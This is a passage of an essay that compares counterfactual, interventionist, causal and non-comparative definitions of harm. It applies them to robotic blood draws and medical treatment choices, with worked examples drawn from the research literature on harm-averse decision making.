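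The causal model is the hardest of the three to supply, because it must specify what would have happened to the same person under the default. When no reliable model is available, Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest harm that the success rates allow, which is 0.5 in the phlebotomist example. This keeps the robot within the chosen ratio of harm to benefit. However, a robot that causes no harm, because it fails only when the phlebotomist would also have failed, gets the same penalty as one that causes the most harm possible.

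Auditors face a similar limit. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can infer about the harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause. They found that even if the system acts on an internal model that correctly predicts the results of each decision, an observer who sees the decisions and their results can only narrow the expected harm to a range.

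Another approach is to assume a correlation between a person's outcomes under two actions, which no data can reveal, and see how much the answer depends on it. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a system to make a series of treatment decisions and penalize it for the harm rate, the share of people who would have done better under a reference action chosen in advance. The harm rate depends on this correlation, so they recommend trying a range of values.

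Li and colleagues tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy that ignored harm had a harm rate of 26.8%. With a penalty weight of 5, the rate fell to 8.1%, 10.9% or 11.3%, depending on whether they assumed a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1, but the average outcome was 13% to 16% worse. The comparison may not be fully consistent, because the paper lists the same 26.8% for all three correlations, although its formula makes the harm rate depend on the correlation. A harm rate also doesn't reflect severity, so a wasted needle stick would count the same as a damaged nerve. Li and colleagues also define a version that measures the size of the loss.

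The reasons a robot fails to draw blood can help in estimating whether a nurse would have succeeded. In 97 of MagicNurse's 338 failures in Shanghai, the robot couldn't angle its needle into a vein at the side of the arm, which a nurse probably could have done. The other failures, mostly caused by thin veins and sudden movements, might have happened with a nurse too.

If a nurse would have succeeded in only those 97 cases, the expected harm compared with a nurse, using the values above, is about 0.16 per person punctured. If a nurse would have succeeded in all 338, it is about 0.57. The Zoucheng trial did not allow a nurse to try after a robotic failure. Allowing this would narrow the range, although the first needle may already have damaged the vein or upset the patient.

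## Objections to the counterfactual measure, and its rivals

Some objections to the counterfactual measure, including one about simple counting, would remain even with perfect records of when a nurse would have succeeded.

### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made them ill. They rank six outcomes from worst to best:

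1. death within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists even strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 stay latent (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get highly resistant disease (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get resistant disease (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

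Suppose a hospital changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better as would do worse. It first compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. Let p be the share of patients who would die untreated and would get highly resistant disease from the antibiotics. Then a share 1/2 + p of patients would do better with the antibiotics and 1/2 − p would do worse. Since p is between 0 and 1/6, the hospital switches to the antibiotics.

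Weak antibiotics beat strong ones by the same margin, so the hospital switches again. But after these two apparent improvements, between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients are worse off than they would have been under the original policy of no treatment.

The same thing could happen to a company that approves each software update for a blood-drawing robot by counting the patients who do better than before. Three patients are enough to show it:

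| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Clean draw | Bruise | Failed draw |
| Version 2 | Failed draw | Clean draw | Bruise |
| Version 3 | Bruise | Failed draw | Clean draw |

Each version is better than the one before it for two of the three patients, but version 1 is also better than version 3 for two of the three. This circle can't arise when first-stick success is the only outcome measured. With only two possible results, the share of patients who do better minus the share who do worse equals the difference in success rates, and success rates can always be ranked consistently.

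Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to counting people without considering how much each gains or loses. A good reply is that the formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss. If the current treatment is the default, their rule permits a switch only when the gain in expected utility is at least λ times the expected harm. Harm is never negative, so no permitted switch can lower expected utility. A chain of switches that each raised it could never lead back to the original treatment.

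The reply has a drawback. If the outcome numbers 1 to 6 serve as utilities, all three tuberculosis treatments average 3.5, so at any λ above zero the hospital keeps whichever treatment it already has. Other utilities break the tie, but Sawant and Stensrud give one plausible set that ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another that reverses the order. Their preferred method, ranking treatments by expected utility, also depends on which utilities are chosen.

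Adding up small harms can produce a different circular ranking. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One early death seems worse than five million headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept about that risk when they drive out to buy a painkiller. Yet those risks add up to five expected deaths, which seems worse than the one early death.

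Beckers and colleagues reply that people ignore a tiny risk from driving but exaggerate the same risk from, say, poisonous gas, so the comparisons involve two different judgments of risk. This explains the circle better than it justifies either judgment. The makers of a blood-drawing robot would still have to decide whether enough bruises could outweigh one permanent nerve injury, as they could if harms were simply added up.

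### What no trial can observe

A robot and a nurse can't both make the first puncture in the same vein. Dawid and Senn (2023) stress in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that nobody can know a treatment's effect on an individual before the decision, or even after seeing the outcome.

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) describes an alternative that avoids the problem. Under its interventionist definition, a treatment harms a patient if people with the same known features do worse on average with it than without it. A randomized trial can measure both averages.

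They argue that this fits medical practice. A doctor who chooses either of two equally successful treatments meets the standard of care, even though some patients would have done better with the other. They also warn that when the outcome is death, avoiding counterfactual harm generally means more people die.

A small change to the two treatments in the last section shows why. Treatment 1 saves 80% of patients and kills no one. Suppose treatment 2 now saves 81% and kills 19%, half of whom would have recovered untreated. At λ = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.81 − 0.095 = 0.715, below treatment 1's 0.80, so a harm-averse machine chooses treatment 1, and ten more patients in every thousand die than with treatment 2.

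Someone who thinks it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one may accept that trade-off. But no one could identify the people the policy spared, or check afterward that it had spared them.

The interventionist definition is awkward too, because it implies that a draw that misses the vein does no harm if blood draws help people like this patient on average. That is a reasonable way to judge the decision to try, but an odd way to describe what happened to someone who was stuck with a needle and got no blood test.

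### Learning from what patients choose

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that data can reveal more about individuals than a trial's averages do. Suppose that in a trial, 10% of patients who take a drug die, and so do 10% of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The averages are the same in both cases, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug would want to know which is true.

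Mueller and Pearl's solution is to combine the trial with a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In their main example, which uses invented data, 49% of men in the trial survive with the drug and 21% without it. In the survey, 70% of men take the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't.

The men who avoided the drug and survived make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. The same share would survive if nobody took the drug, so every man who took it would have died without it. The men who took the drug and survived make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The same share would survive if everyone took it, so every man who avoided it would have died with it. The drug would therefore save 49% of men and kill 21%.

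Women have almost the same trial results, but only 27% of those who choose the drug survive. The same reasoning shows that the drug would save 28% of women and kill none. Usually the data give only a range for the share saved and the share killed. The exact answers here depend on the men in this invented example making remarkably well-informed choices.

In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply that researchers can detect the same danger from ordinary averages if they take account of what each patient intended to do. The drug cuts survival from 70% to zero among the men who would have avoided it. They prove more generally that, with both kinds of data, a counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when the average effect is harmful among either those who would choose the treatment or those who would avoid it.

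This seems right about detecting harm, though it leaves open how much weight a machine should give to possible harm. Both analyses also assume that people respond to a treatment the same way inside and outside a trial. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinicians rarely rely on this assumption, partly because joining a study can change patients' fears and expectations.

A trial that randomly assigned people to Aletta or a phlebotomist could use the idea with little extra work by first asking everyone which they would choose. People who know their veins are difficult might mostly prefer a phlebotomist. If Aletta did worse than phlebotomists with that group and better with everyone else, the overall averages could hide the difference.

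### When an upper limit is enough

A hospital may not need to know the exact amount of harm. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider the rule of treating only if the share of patients who benefit is more than 1 + λ times the share harmed. This is the same as requiring

share harmed < (success rate with treatment − success rate without) / λ.

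If the largest share the data allow is below this limit, the true share is too. Watson and Beckers combine the 49% and 21% from Mueller and Pearl's trial with a different invented survey. At λ = 2, the share harmed must be below 14%.

| Evidence or assumption | Largest possible share harmed | Decision at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 21% | Undecided |
| Trial and survey | 16% | Undecided |
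| Both, if treatment never lowers any type of patient's chance of recovery | 11.5% | Treat |
| Both, if treatment never turns a recovery into a death | 0% | Treat |

The third row depends on an assumption that the data could have contradicted but can't confirm, so a doctor who doubts that assumption has to rely on the second row instead.

For blood draws, suppose a phlebotomist succeeds with 95% of patients and λ is 10. A robot that succeeds with 99.6% passes no matter which patients it fails with, because it gains 4.6 percentage points and can harm at most 0.4% of patients, less than the limit of 0.46%. A robot that succeeds with 97% has a limit of 0.2%. It fails with 30 patients in a thousand, so it passes only if the phlebotomist would also fail with at least 28 of those 30, and that overlap can't be observed.

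Watson and Beckers also allow for chance in what happens to each patient, which raises a further difficulty. Suppose two equally skilled phlebotomists each have a 95% chance of success with any vein, and whether they succeed is a matter of luck. In 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of cases, the first would fail and the second would succeed. By this measure, the first harms nearly one patient in 20, even though the two are equally skilled. Watson and Beckers suggest using the harm rate of a treatment with no effect as a guide when choosing λ.

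### Someone else would have done it

Suppose a robot tears a patient's vein, and the phlebotomist who would otherwise have drawn the blood would have torn it too. If the phlebotomist is the default, the robot caused no harm by the counterfactual measure. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption.

Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. They hold Eve's behavior fixed. Eve didn't in fact rob Bob, so without Alice's theft he would still have his clubs. In other cases, such as when someone shoots a captive to prevent a death by torture, they let the second person's behavior change. The two kinds of case can have the same causal structure, so the person using the formula has to decide whether to hold the second person's behavior fixed.

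Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that this leaves too much freedom to get the answer one wants. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, they propose two conditions. An action harms someone if

- the person ends up below a default level of utility, d, and
- the action, rather than an available alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

Their test for causation can hold fixed anything that actually happened, including the fact that the phlebotomist never touched the arm. The robot therefore harmed the patient with the torn vein. The amount of harm in *Quantifying Harm* is

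max{0, min(d, U′) − U},

where U is the person's actual utility and U′ is the utility of the better outcome. If several better outcomes are possible, the largest result counts.

The default level also separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A waiter in the United States expects a tip of about $20 on a $100 bill. If a customer has only $5 in cash and leaves $1, the loss is $4, because $5 was the most the customer could have left. In a country where nobody expects a tip, leaving nothing does no harm.

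With the values from the last section, a successful blood draw is worth 9 to the patient, no draw is worth 0 and a failed draw is worth −1. If d is 0, a failed draw has a harm of 1, and a robot that declines to draw does no harm. If the patient has a claim to a blood test, d might be 9. Declining then has a harm of 9 whenever another draw would have worked, and a failed draw has a harm of 10. A successful draw is harmless even if d is 10, the value of a sample without a puncture, because no available action provides such a sample.

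The two groups disagree about the original pair of treatments. Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after receiving it and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those. Richens and colleagues reply that treatment 1 is merely less effective for these people, since none of them would have done better untreated.

Beckers and colleagues also object that, with no treatment as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. That is true, but Richens and colleagues don't minimize harm alone. Half of patients survive without treatment, so leaving them untreated scores 0.5. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, which is lower only if λ is above 3.

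The causal definition can also overcount harm. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who leaves a soldier to drown, and an enemy then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second enemy would have killed the soldier instead. The causal test can hold the second enemy's inaction fixed and so classify the officer's choice as harmful, even though no choice could have saved the soldier.

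For robots, pre-emption probably matters more after an accident than before one. Engineers choosing between two methods mainly need to know how many veins each will tear, while a patient seeking compensation needs to know who tore their vein.

### A skilled draw after a refusal

If utility covers only health, the counterfactual, interventionist and causal definitions of harm give no reason to respect a patient's refusal, and neither does a rule that bans only net harm. A useful blood draw leaves the patient 9 units of utility better off than no draw, even if the patient refused it.

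Defenders of these definitions can reply that utility covers whatever the patient cares about, including control over their own body. Suppose a puncture after a refusal lowers the patient's utility by an extra c. The draw is then worth 9 − c, so it is harmful only if c is more than 9. If the sample is worth 100 instead of 10, c must be more than 99. On this account, a valuable enough test can outweigh a refusal, whereas in law a competent patient can refuse even a test that would save their life.

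Designers could make c very large for every refusal, but it would then encode a ban on drawing blood after a refusal instead of measuring how much the patient minds. A separate consent condition seems better, because engineers can test it without estimating anyone's utility.

### Injury as harm in itself

Some philosophers define harm without comparing outcomes. Richens and colleagues cite Elizabeth Harman, who holds that causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm them. On this view, a painful blood draw is a harm no matter how useful the sample is.

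The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin developed an account of this kind in a 1999 article on wrongful life, the idea that a person can be wronged by being born. In one of her examples, which *A Causal Analysis of Harm* retells, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river. Beckers and colleagues hold that whether this is harm depends on the default and on whether a gentler rescue was possible. On Shiffrin's account, the broken arm is a harm even though the rescue leaves the woman much better off, but the rescuer can justify causing it because doing so prevented a greater harm.

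Shiffrin contrasts this with a rich man who drops gold from a plane as a gift to strangers and breaks one recipient's arm. The gold may benefit the recipient more than the temporary injury harms him, but Shiffrin doesn't think that justifies injuring him without his consent. She thinks injuring someone who can't be asked can be justified to prevent a greater harm, but not merely to provide a gain.

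This distinction works well for needles. Drawing blood from an unconscious patient who needs an urgent potassium test resembles the rescue. A different case arises if a robot gives an unconscious patient a cosmetic injection of botulinum toxin because she has had several before and would probably be pleased. If she is pleased, the injection counts as a benefit on a comparative measure, but on Shiffrin's account the robot has harmed her for a mere gain, and only her actual consent could have justified it.

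The boundary can be hard to draw. Doctors also use botulinum toxin to prevent migraines, so nearly the same injection can prevent suffering in one patient and smooth the forehead of another. A screening test falls in between, because it prevents serious illness in a few people and finds nothing in most.

Richens and colleagues object that a list of bad conditions leaves out some harms. Stealing half of someone's lottery winnings harms them, even though they are still rich. A robot whose only objective was to avoid causing the listed conditions would also never draw blood, which is the same problem that Asimov's First Law has. Designers would need a second rule for when harm is justified, and that rule would have to settle most of the hard cases.

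### Four cases compared

None of the comparative definitions specifies which preferences to use when a person's preferences change over time. Suppose a customer enjoys a tattoo for 10 years, gaining 1 unit of utility a year, and then dislikes it for 20 years, losing 2 a year. Over the 30 years, the customer loses 30 units compared with having no tattoo, but there is no loss if only the preferences on the day of the tattoo count.

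The table compares each procedure with not doing it, and counts regret over the customer's whole life. The default utility in the causal definition is the utility the person would have had without the procedure. The blood draw after a refusal is skilled and medically useful. Mueller and Pearl's bounds have no column because they are a way of estimating counterfactual harm.

| Case | Counterfactual | Interventionist | Causal | Non-comparative |
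|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful draw | No harm | No harm if such draws help on average | No harm | Harm, justified by the test and consent |
| Failed draw | Harm | No harm if such draws help on average | Harm | Harm, covered by consent to the attempt |
| Draw after refusal | Harm only if the refusal outweighs the test | Harm only if refusals outweigh the test on average | Harm only if the refusal outweighs the test | Harm, with no consent to justify it |
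| Tattoo later regretted | Harm if regret outweighs enjoyment | No harm if similar customers gain on average | Harm if regret outweighs enjoyment | Harm from the start, justified by consent |
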